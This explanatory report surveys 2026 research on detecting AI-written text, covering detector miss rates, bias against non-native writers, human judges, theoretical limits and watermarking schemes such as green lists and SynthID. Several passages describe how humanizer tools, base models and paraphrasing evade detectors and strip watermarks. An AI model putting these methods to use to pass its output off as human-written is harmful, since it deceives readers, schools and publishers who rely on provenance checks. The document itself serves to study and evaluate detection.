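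Nakajima and Mizuno found much higher miss rates in scientific prose, and the rates varied by the model that wrote it. They tested 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each version reduced human-written abstracts to their key points and wrote new abstracts from those points. The researchers ran 400 of each version's abstracts through Pangram and counted a miss only when it labelled the text fully human. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's abstracts and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta and the newest in the set. Its miss rate also varied by field, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences.

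Miss rates did not rise steadily with a model's release date. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors to measure how much detection depends on having seen a model's text before. They set the thresholds so that the detectors would wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on a model's own output typically caught 99.9% of that model's abstracts. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the abstracts from 18 of 20 new versions. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 27%, and Muse-Glimmer, at 4%, the two models whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'. Pangram presumably does well on GPT-5 because it has since been trained on GPT-5's text.

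Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, each specialised for one model, and flagged any abstract that at least one of them identified as AI-written. This caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on text from all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts, but it missed a third of the abstracts Muse-Glimmer wrote.

Pangram retired the version they tested, 3.3.2, on 30 September 2026, and its successor may well catch Muse-Glimmer's text. The same version had missed none of the passages written from simple prompts in Epoch AI's test a few months earlier. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the models and kind of text it was measured on, and one new model can make it obsolete.

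### When a model polishes a person's draft

In August 2026, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested what happens to scholars who have a model improve their prose. They took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25. Gemini 3 Flash refined each abstract, and also wrote a new one from the full article. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram and GPTZero flagged these shares:

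| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| The same, refined by the model | 64% | 38% |
| Originals, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| The same, refined by the model | 80% | 49% |

Karr and colleagues treat the flags on refined abstracts as a failure because, in their study, refinement represents the language help that many guidelines allow. Pangram also flagged 97% of the abstracts the model wrote from the article. Scholars would therefore usually be flagged whether they had the model polish a draft or write the whole abstract.

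The flags do look correct as judgments about the wording, though. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older originals, and the refined versions differed only in that a model had reworked them. The researchers' term, "light" editing, understates the task, because the prompt asked for a rewrite that improved the prose and did not limit the model to correcting grammar. Pangram's result here is a fair guide to whether the sentences are the author's own, but an examiner would be wrong to punish anyone for a flag, because it shows almost nothing about whether the research and argument are. The experiment did not test whether detectors also flag text after a pure grammar check.

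GPTZero's lower figures are odd, because the company's stated policy is to class AI-polished text as AI. The detector probably failed to find traces of the model, rather than being designed to ignore them.

The flags on unmodified recent abstracts are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how they were written. Pangram flagged 2% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of those in theology. The most likely cause seems to be that theology scholars use AI more. A natural resemblance between theologians' prose and a chatbot's is a less likely explanation, because Pangram flagged none of the older theology abstracts. Pangram may also detect AI more easily in theology, where it flagged 92% of the refined abstracts, against 74% in chemistry, but that gap is far too small to account for a thirteenfold difference.

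Open detectors that rely on predictability make the opposite error on polished text, often classifying it as human. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started from 1,800 human texts and had four small open models write new texts and rewrite existing ones. At thresholds that flag 1% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% of the text that the models wrote directly but only 31% of the human texts that they had rewritten. For Binoculars, the figures were 94% and 15%. When a model rewrote its own text instead, Fast-DetectGPT still caught 78% and Binoculars 83%. Apparently, enough of the person's surprising choices survive the rewrite to keep the text looking human. Pangram could easily classify a polished essay as AI while Binoculars classifies it as human.

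### Text rewritten to escape detection

A humanizer is a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Its effect depends heavily on the combination of tool and detector. Jabarian and Imas put all their AI passages through one commercial humanizer. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones, while Originality.ai missed about 5% of longer passages and up to 21% of shorter ones, and GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. A year later, Karr and colleagues used a different commercial tool on their academic abstracts, and Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of the results. The polished abstracts were flagged far more often than these disguised ones, so a school that punishes on a detector's verdict would be far more likely to punish honest authors who had their prose refined than someone who disguised text that a model wrote from scratch.

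Humanizers also damage the text they rewrite. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) audited 11 commercial tools with a program that checked whether numbers, dates, names and quoted passages survived. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these in 35 to 65% of the documents that contained any. No tool kept more than 4 of the 15 quoted passages word for word.

Each tool's figure has a wide margin of error because only 20 documents contained anything to check. Also, only six of the 15 quoted passages were statements by named people. The rest were things like sample phrases and terms, where changing a word does not necessarily make the text false. But when Wang and colleagues counted only numbers and names, ten of the 11 tools still altered at least one number or name in a fifth or more of the documents. The tools that best evaded detectors did not clearly do the most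 damage. In a non-fiction book, a changed figure or an invented quotation harms readers whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

Some tests in 2026 found that rewriting made AI text easier to detect, but only by some measures. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) ran nine open detectors on AI text before and after a program paraphrased it. AUROC rose for five of the detectors, but all nine caught fewer AI texts at a threshold that flags 1% of human texts. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94, for example, while its catch rate fell from 74% to 68%.

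Both can happen because paraphrasing made the AI texts' scores more alike. AI texts that had looked human now scored higher than most of the human texts, which raised the AUROC, while some that had been well above the strict threshold fell below it. When Shill and Nandi paraphrased the human texts as well, the improvement vanished, because the detectors had partly been detecting the paraphrasing program.

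Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, had a small open model rewrite machine text three times to make it sound more human. Their detector caught all of the texts before the rewriting and 95% after it, and its average score fell slightly. They nevertheless describe the rewritten texts as easier to detect. The texts did move further from human writing on one measure, the share of verbs that were distinct, which rose from 77% to 92%, compared with 57% in human texts. The detector also flagged 76% of human-written academic abstracts at its default threshold, so its high catch rate is weak evidence that it can tell machine text from human text.

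### Very short texts

All detectors have less evidence to work with in a short text. In the 2025 test, for example, the Amazon customer reviews averaged 80 words. Even with thresholds fitted to the genre, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of the human-written reviews, Originality.ai 1.7% and Pangram 0.5%. On reviews of fewer than 50 words, GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3% and Pangram about 2%, and Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short to score.

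Open detectors can do much worse on short texts. Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words and kept the thresholds that flag 1% of human writing at normal lengths. RADAR, an open classifier, then flagged 61% of the human texts. Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only 1% of them, but the share of AI texts it caught fell from 72% to 32%. Novels are long enough to avoid this problem, which mainly affects reviews, blurbs, social media posts and exam answers.

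### Writers whose first language is not English

The best-known criticism of detectors dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones, according to *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026). Schnell reports that 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

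Those 18 essays had unusually low perplexity. Language learners tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler phrases, which makes their words easier to predict. The 2025 thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, which reprints the study, describes a further experiment that supports this explanation. False flags fell sharply when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and rose when they had it simplify the vocabulary of the American essays.

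The leading commercial detectors no longer work this way, and the best retest found no such bias in one of them. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American public policy programme between 2020 and 2025. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have been used. The researchers found no sign of extra false positives for international applicants or for applicants who had taken an English test.

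In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Comparison with the older essays suggests that a larger share of international applicants used AI. Without that comparison, the gap might look like bias. These applicants write better English than most learners, so the result may not carry over to a first-year student's homework.

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the 2023 test in Czech and found that essays by learners were less predictable than those by native-speaking schoolchildren, the opposite of the English result. Learners make mistakes with Czech's complicated word endings, which makes their text harder for a language model to predict and outweighs the effect of their limited vocabulary. The researchers tried a simple word-count detector, a trained neural classifier and a commercial product, and found no systematic bias against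 learners in any of them. They also measured the original English essays again with a newer language model, and the TOEFL essays were still clearly more predictable. An English detector that relies on perplexity could therefore still be biased against learners.

Retests of open detectors are less reassuring. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers, each in its original version and as corrected by a human editor. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. On those from 2018 to 2022, the false-positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% (Binoculars) to 100% (a basic test of word predictability). Human editing raised the share that Fast-DetectGPT flagged from 25% to 32%, but lowered the share flagged by MAGE, a classifier, from 17% to 8%. The data set contains no native speakers,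 so it can't measure bias against non-native writers, but it does show that some open detectors can wrongly flag nearly all of such a group's writing.

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared four open detectors on American school essays by English learners and other pupils. All four had lower recall for English learners. Recall here appears to mean the share of human essays that a detector recognises as human. The best detector scored 0.77 for learners and 0.85 for the rest. The paper defines its measures loosely, so the direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size.

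Together these studies suggest that detectors in 2023 were biased against non-native writers, mostly because they relied on how predictable a text was, and that some free tools still are. Non-native writers now face a different risk, because many have good reason to ask a model to smooth their English, and Pangram flags most abstracts that a model has refined.

### What human readers can spot

In a study that Dibia cites, readers did no better than guessing at spotting AI text, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. In another, readers trying to tell AI poems from human ones were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

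Even people who work with texts professionally often misjudge whether AI wrote them. In a test included in the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. Eight experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery also had difficulty telling real abstracts from generated ones. The admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues did better but still made many mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.70 measured against GPTZero's verdicts.

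People who often write with chatbots are better than others at recognizing AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were AI-written and to explain each judgment. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half from the same headlines. Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written. This is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five who regularly used the models for editing, copywriting or fiction flagged 93% of the AI articles in the same batch and about 4% of the human ones.

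The majority vote of those five readers was wrong on one of the 300 articles. The set included articles by o1-pro, then a new and stronger OpenAI model, and articles that a model had paraphrased or disguised. The vote caught all 30 disguised o1-pro articles, while Pangram caught 90%, GPTZero 47% and Binoculars 7%. Only Pangram came close to the five readers overall.

In their explanations, the experienced readers pointed to particular words that chatbots overuse, formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings and the way models avoid repeating "says". The inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and wrongly believed that people make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines.

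Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader in a first trial and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so the result shows how well a carefully chosen panel of five can do, but not how well regular ChatGPT users do in general. The vote also hid large differences between the five. One wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. Another relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing, caught only 17% of the o1-pro articles and missed all of the disguised ones.

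## Whether better language models will make detection impossible

Detectors could not identify text from a model that wrote exactly as people do. In 2023, two groups of researchers published theorems about what happens as models approach that point. Sadasivan et al., in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, concluded that even the best detector would eventually do little better than guessing. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that detection stays possible if there is enough text. Schnell notes that the two results are compatible. The disagreement is about how close models will come to human writing and how much text a detector will have to work with.

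### A limit on every possible detector

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Imagine that only three texts exist. People write them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model writes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. TV is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

TV = ½ × Σ |P_human(x) − P_model(x)| = ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1

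The total variation distance (TV) between human and model writing is 0 if people and the model write every text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text. Nobody can compute it for real prose, because that would require summing over every possible text. The definition does imply that, for any set of texts, the model's chance of producing one of them exceeds people's chance by at most TV.

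The total variation distance (TV) between AI and human texts is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its catch rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of human texts catches at most 11% of AI texts.

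The limit on the AUROC follows from this, because the AUROC is also the area under a graph of the catch rate against the false-positive rate. At a TV of 0.1, the best conceivable graph starts at a catch rate of 0.1, climbs in a straight line to 1 and stays there. The area it misses is a triangle with two sides of 0.9, which is 0.405, so the AUROC is at most 0.595. In general:

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

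Better algorithms and more training data can bring a detector closer to this ceiling but not above it. The theorem doesn't show that TV will ever be small. Sadasivan et al. expected it to shrink as models improved, but the 2025 journal version of their work presents the bound more cautiously, as an insight into the difficulties of detection.

### Why a longer text is easier to judge

Chakraborty and colleagues point out that small differences between human and machine writing become easier to detect in longer texts. In their simplest case, a text consists of n sentences, all drawn independently from either the human or the machine distribution. If TV is 0.1 for a single sentence, the model writes some category of sentence 10 percentage points more often than people do. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of people's sentences and 30% of the model's fall into it. A single sentence is almost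 no evidence of who wrote the text, but in 500 sentences we would expect about 100 from a person and 150 from the model, so a detector can count them and put its cut-off at 125.

A standard result called the Chernoff bound limits how often a count strays that far from its average. Here it puts each of the two error rates at no more than exp(−n·TV²/2), or 8.2%. Subtracting both from 1 gives a minimum for the TV of the whole text:

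TV over n sentences ≥ 1 − 2·exp(−n·TV²/2) = 1 − 2·exp(−2.5) = 0.836

This is a cautious minimum, since both error rates in the example are below 1%. Chakraborty and colleagues then convert the TV into an AUROC with the formula above, which would give about 0.987. But that formula is an upper bound, which the best detector doesn't always reach. A TV of 0.836 guarantees only that the best detector has an AUROC of at least 1/2 + TV/2, or about 0.918.

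The same calculation for other lengths and other gaps shows how much a whole novel helps:

| TV per sentence | Paragraph (10 sentences) | Long chapter (500) | Novel (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | no guarantee | 0.836 | over 0.999 |
| 0.05 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 0.996 |
| 0.02 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 0.264 |

Halving the statistical gap between human and AI writing quadruples the amount of text a detector needs for the same guarantee of accuracy. So if models keep improving, detectors should fail on short reviews and single paragraphs long before they fail on novels.

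The guarantee holds even in the worst case, where people and models write the same things at slightly different rates. If instead 10% of a model's sentences were of a kind that people never write, 30 sentences would be enough to identify it 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Real chatbots probably fall somewhere between these extremes, which would help explain why detectors often succeed with only a few hundred words.

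Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether more text makes detection easier, using news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs alongside text from models such as GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. When a simple classifier received two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. The AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from about 0.5 to 0.9 as passages grew longer. Paraphrasing reduced one detector's performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped.

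Their estimate that the best detector's AUROC rises from 0.58 with single words to 0.97 with six-word sequences is less convincing. Six-word sequences rarely repeat in a collection of 500 passages, so even two collections of human text would look very different by this measure.

### Sentences in a real book

The sentences of a novel aren't independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to texts made up of separate groups, such as topics, whose sentences depend on one another only within the group. A number ρ, from 0 to 1, describes how strongly the earlier sentences in a group determine the next one. With groups of ten sentences and a total variation distance of 0.1 per sentence, the extended theorem no longer guarantees detection once ρ passes about 0.056, however long the book is, because the correction for dependence grows as fast as the evidence.

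That is a weakness of the proof more than of detection. If a novel has 500 independent scenes, a detector could use one sentence from each and recover the 0.836. But this doesn't fix the problem that the same person wrote all 500 scenes. An author's habits run through the whole book, and the theorem compares the model with people in general.

Suppose a novelist naturally writes 27% of her sentences in the category from the earlier example, where the human average is 20%, the model's rate is 30% and the cut-off is 25%. The detector would wrongly flag a 500-sentence sample of her writing about 85% of the time, and a 5,000-sentence novel more than 99.9% of the time. More text gives a more precise estimate of her rate, but that rate isn't evidence that she used a model. Trained detectors reduce this risk by combining many features, since few people resemble a chatbot in all of them.

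Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild in an exam writes differently from a novelist on a fifteenth revision, and a general detector has to separate every such group from every model. According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), this makes the problem lopsided, because developers can generate as much text as they like from a model and learn its distribution, but they can't do the same for all the people whose work the detector will be used on.

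### Books that mix human and AI passages

A detector needs more text when an AI-written book contains human passages. In *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of sentences needed grows in proportion to 1/((1 − α)²·TV²), where α is the share of the text that reads like human writing and TV measures how much the rest differs from human writing. If half the sentences are human-like, a detector needs four times as much text as it would if none were, and if 90% are, it needs a hundred times as much. Even text that a model wrote alone has an α above zero, because models also produce stock sentences such as "Thank you for your letter".

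*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives the matching guarantee for long texts, which replaces TV² in the exponent with (1 − α)²·TV², where α is the share of human-like sentences. For a novel of 5,000 sentences with a TV of 0.1 per sentence, the TV of the whole novel is guaranteed to be at least 0.996 if half the sentences are human-like and 0.264 if 80% are. If 90% are, the formula gives no useful lower bound.

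These figures assume that the detector pools the whole book. If the 10% that a model wrote is one block of 500 sentences, a detector that looked at that block alone would be back at 0.836. Scoring a book in windows, as Pangram does, helps find such a block but not scattered AI sentences, which are much harder to detect. Each additional window also adds another chance of a false positive.

### People who write like chatbots

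The gap between human and AI writing can also shrink if people start to write like models. Word counts in published prose are weak evidence of this. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), for example, tracks AI-associated vocabulary in news writing, but journalists may have pasted in a chatbot's sentences. Unscripted speech is better evidence, since people rarely read a chatbot's words aloud in conversation.

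*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examined unscripted spoken English and found it plausible that people are picking up AI-associated words through repeated exposure. It also considers another explanation, that the words were already spreading and AI only sped this up. But some speakers may have started to avoid "delve", which now carries a stigma, particularly in scientific writing.

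Nobody has shown that this has made detectors less accurate, but tests for false positives that use text written before ChatGPT could not detect such an effect. A few borrowed words probably matter little to a detector that weighs whole passages, but borrowed sentence rhythms and paragraph endings would matter more.

### Whether the gap has closed

A detector's test results also set a minimum for TV, because under the theorem its catch rate minus its false-positive rate can't exceed TV. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram made no mistakes on human passages or on AI passages written from plain prompts. Allowing for chance in samples of a few hundred, TV was at least about 0.98 for those 500-word passages, far above the 0.1 at which detection collapses. The same subtraction gives a minimum of about 0.9 for passages in which the models imitated an author, and about 0.5 for Gemini's imitations of scientists.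 A better detector might raise these minimums.

Misses on new models don't show that the gap between human and AI text has closed either. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors caught nearly all the abstracts by the model they had been trained on, with few false positives, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.98. Pangram therefore probably missed most of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts because that model's style was new to it.

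Studies disagree about whether text by newer language models is harder to detect. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested three generations of models as both writers and detectors. The middle generation's accuracy fell from about 62% on text by older models to 58% on text by the newest. The newest generation was more accurate throughout, but it also did worst on text by the newest models. General-purpose models are weak detectors, though, so we can infer little about specialised detectors from these results.

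*LLMTrace* (2025) found the reverse with trained detectors. One detector's F1, a score that falls when it misses AI texts or flags human ones, was 0.109 higher for each year later that the model writing the text was released. This is probably because the older models in the test were small open ones that the training data barely covered. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a model's release date.

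### Why assistants don't write like people

Sadasivan et al.'s pessimism about detection depends on better models writing more like people. This is roughly true of base models, but instruction tuning moves assistants towards answers that people rate highly, which aren't typical of human writing. Chakraborty et al. likewise point out that a model that helps people write could have a better distribution of text than the human one, which would make it detectable.

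People who rate chatbots' answers favour particular writing habits. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of votes on LMArena, a public site where people compare such answers, that found a strong preference for headings, lists and bold type. Companies also have little reason to make an assistant sound like a random person, because most customers want clear and predictable answers. And since one assistant serves millions of people, its habits appear in a huge number of texts, from which detector companies can learn them.

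So the bound could start to matter if developers aimed for human-like prose instead of well-rated answers. Base models are the clearest case. Detectors already rate much of their text as human, and *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flags the larger ones less often. Further training on ordinary human prose, or on one writer's work, also moves a model's output closer to human writing. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated rewriting can bring TV arbitrarily close to zero if a single parameter captures how people write across all prompts. The paper also extends the analysis to a rewriting rule learned directly from human examples, which does not need that assumption.

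Researchers disagree on what to expect. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) quotes both the claim that detection is consistently achievable and the prediction that it will only get harder. A novel's length makes detection easier if people who sell AI-written books keep using ordinary assistants. If they switch to models built to sound like a particular human author, length helps only to the extent that the text still differs from human writing.

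Providers could also make their models' text easier to detect by watermarking it, which shifts word choices in a pattern that a test with the right key can find. This increases the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text, so detection needs less text. However, a separate theorem limits how well strong watermarks can survive rewriting.

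## Watermarks in AI text: how they work and how well they survive editing

A watermark is a pattern that the provider deliberately adds to a model's text, unlike the accidental habits that detectors such as Pangram rely on. A secret key, which is a long random number, steers the model's word choices, and the test for the pattern uses the same key. Whether or not the prose sounds like a chatbot's, detection depends on how much choice the model had over its words, how many of those words remain in the text, and who holds the key.

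### Green words and red words

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023. It repeats four steps for every token:

1. A program combines the secret key with the token just written and feeds the result to a random-number generator. The same key and the same token always give the same result.
2. The generator splits the whole vocabulary into a "green" list, which holds a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
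3. The program adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. The model picks its next token as usual, and the new token produces a new split.

*SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the new probability of a token v as exp(ℓᵥ + δ)/Λ if it is green and exp(ℓᵥ)/Λ if it is red, where ℓᵥ is the raw score and Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose δ is 2 and the green tokens would together have a 25% chance of coming next without the watermark. Adding δ multiplies their weight by e², or about 7.4, so their chance rises to 0.25 × 7.4 / (0.25 × 7.4 + 0.75), or 71%. The model can still choose a red token.

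To test a text, a program with the key recreates every split and counts the green tokens. It needs neither the model nor the prompt, so it avoids the capybara problem. In a text written without the key, about a share γ of the tokens will be green by luck. For T tokens, of which g are green, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what chance would predict, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With T = 200 and γ = 0.25, chance would give about 50 green tokens, plus or minus 6.1. If the program counts 100, then z = 50 / 6.1, or about 8.2, which chance alone would produce less than once in a trillion texts. A common cut-off is z = 4, which gives a false alarm for very roughly one in 30,000 unwatermarked texts.

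Now suppose that a person adds sentences of their own. About a quarter of the new tokens are green by luck, so the surplus stays at 50 while the chance fluctuations grow:

| Human tokens added | All tokens (T) | Green tokens (g) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 400 | 150 | 5.8 |
| 600 | 800 | 250 | 4.1 |
| 1,800 | 2,000 | 550 | 2.6 |

At a cut-off of 4, the test misses the watermark once the model's part falls below about 24% of this text. The model's 200 tokens would still score 8.2 on their own, but the tester doesn't know where they are, and testing every stretch separately causes more false alarms, as it does for other detectors.

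In a text as long as a book, a watermark can still be detectable when most of the text is human-written. If a model wrote a tenth of a 100,000-token novel, and half of the model's tokens are green, the novel has 2,500 more green tokens than expected by chance and z is about 18, even if the model's sentences are scattered throughout. If the model wrote a hundredth of the novel, z is only 1.8.

### A tournament between candidate words

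A green list changes the model's probabilities, which slightly raises the perplexity of the text. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, can avoid this. It draws several candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities, gives each a value computed from the key and the preceding tokens, and compares them in a knockout tournament in which the higher value wins (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026).

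Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could equally well continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4 (invented numbers). The program draws two candidates, possibly the same word twice, and the key gives each word a value of 0 or 1.

- If only "grey" has a 1, it wins unless both draws are "overcast", so its chance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.
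- If only "overcast" has a 1, "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey", so its chance is 0.4² = 0.16.
- If both words have the same value, the tournament changes nothing, and the chance of "grey" is still 0.4.

The four combinations of values are equally likely, and the average of 0.64, 0.16, 0.4 and 0.4 is 0.4, the probability the model started with. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for one round: p′(x) = (1 + g(x) − q) × p(x), where g(x) is the word's value and q is the total probability of all words whose value is 1. The full system runs several rounds, each with fresh values. The detector recomputes the values of the words in the text, and these values average about 0.5 if nobody used the key.

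The guarantee that the watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged covers only a single response. With a fixed key, a model's answers to the same prompt become more alike. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that does change the probabilities. Google's own comparison of nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, with and without the watermark, found no difference in users' ratings, but Google published only totals. Nemecek and colleagues later tested the public version on two open-weight models with 500 prompts each, and the watermark changed the prose no more than a different random seed did.

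### Text that leaves the model no choice

After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right answer is "Mathematica". If the model gives it a probability of 99%, the two draws are the same word 98% of the time, and the tournament then has no effect. For one round, the chance that the winning word has a value of 1 is ½ plus a quarter of the chance that the draws differ. This chance is 62% for the weather sentence but only 50.5% for Newton's book. To reach z = 4 from a single round, a detector would need about 280 tokens like the one in the weather sentence, or about 160,000 like "Mathematica".

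Watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked text, Nemecek and colleagues caught 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens and 56 to 59% at 400. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that two versions of the SynthID detector caught 98% and 100% of marked passages of 1,000 tokens. The two groups used different detectors and set-ups, so length may not explain the whole gap. Still, a watermark test will probably miss many watermarked blurbs and short reviews and catch most unedited watermarked chapters.

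Watermarks are especially hard to detect in computer code. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, detection on code was close to guessing (AUROC 0.55 and 0.57), and between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. Formulaic prose such as legal notices should behave somewhat like code. Perplexity-based detectors tend to mistake such text for AI writing, whereas watermark tests tend to miss it when it is AI-written.

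Proofreading also adds little text that could carry a watermark. When Claude returns a person's draft with the commas fixed, nearly every word is the person's, and Anthropic says the corrections may be too few to register. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also warns that proofread human text can carry the mark. Both statements can be true because detection depends on length here too. If a green-list model freely chose 3% of the tokens in a 1,300-token essay, z would be about 0.6, but in a 100,000-token novel it would be about 5.5. Grammar corrections allow less choice than free prose, so the real scores would be lower. Still, a novelist who has a chatbot proofread a manuscript can't be sure the book will stay unmarked.

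A translation by Claude carries the full watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word. But the watermark can't settle most disputes over authorship because, as Anthropic acknowledges, it doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

### What editing does to the mark

The split at each position depends on a window of preceding tokens, so replacing one token spoils its own score and the scores of the next few tokens, whose windows include it. The window's length varies by scheme. If someone replaces a fifth of the tokens at random, about 64% of the scores remain intact with a window of one token (0.8²) and 33% with a window of four (0.8⁵). In the 200-token example, z would fall from 8.2 to about 5.2 with the short window and 2.7 with the long one.

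Published figures disagree widely on how much of a watermark survives when another model paraphrases the text. The 2025 benchmark WaterPark tested ten watermarks on three open models. Moderate paraphrasing cut SynthID's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%, and one rewrite by ChatGPT cut the rate for every watermark to below 30%. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites these results and reports worse ones of its own. After paraphrasing, the detector missed 58 of the 59 SynthID texts it had originally caught.

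In that July 2026 study, Tamim and Khan used 15 prompts and 30 marked texts per method. Their detector missed 24 of the 30 SynthID texts before any editing, so the 59 rewrites come from only six original texts. They used the SynthID version in MarkLLM, a research toolkit, with Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. They did not test Google's deployed system, whose model, settings and detector may all differ. The study gives courts reason not to accept a watermark result without known error rates, but it is poor evidence of how often Google would recognise a paraphrased Gemini text.

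Even so, the tests point in the same direction. Huo and colleagues rated SynthID's catch rate below 30% when a model paraphrased whole paragraphs, and the green-list scheme's between 30 and 70%. Their own scheme, SAMARK, reached up to 90.2% while flagging 1% of unmarked text. SAMARK marks the meaning of sentences. The model writes many candidate sentences, and the program keeps one whose meaning falls in a region that the key defines, wherever the sentence appears in the text. A paraphrase mostly preserves meaning, so the mark remains. But the model must generate about 47 tokens for every token it delivers, which would be very expensive for a service with millions of users.

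Translation removes SynthID-type watermarks because it replaces the words. If Claude does the translating, the new text carries Claude's watermark instead. Light editing does much less damage, as long as enough of the original words remain.

A proof published in 2024 shows that no watermark can withstand unlimited rewriting by someone who can keep producing new versions and can tell that each is as good as the last. A watermark test with few false positives can flag only a small share of the good answers to a prompt, since otherwise it would often flag human writing. Someone who keeps rewriting will therefore eventually reach a good text that the test doesn't flag. The theorem sets no limit on the effort, so it rules out a permanent watermark but doesn't show that removal is quick or easy in practice.

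Anthropic remarks that once every word has been replaced, it is debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person replaced the words, but if another model did, the text is still AI-generated, and the only watermark it could carry is that model's.

### False alarms

Watermarks are supposed to improve on ordinary detectors because their false-positive rate can be derived mathematically. Dao and colleagues show that the usual guarantee holds only on average over all possible keys, while a provider uses just one. If 90% of keys never flagged human text and the other 10% flagged a tenth of it, the average would be an acceptable 1%, but a provider with one of the bad keys would wrongly flag one human text in ten.

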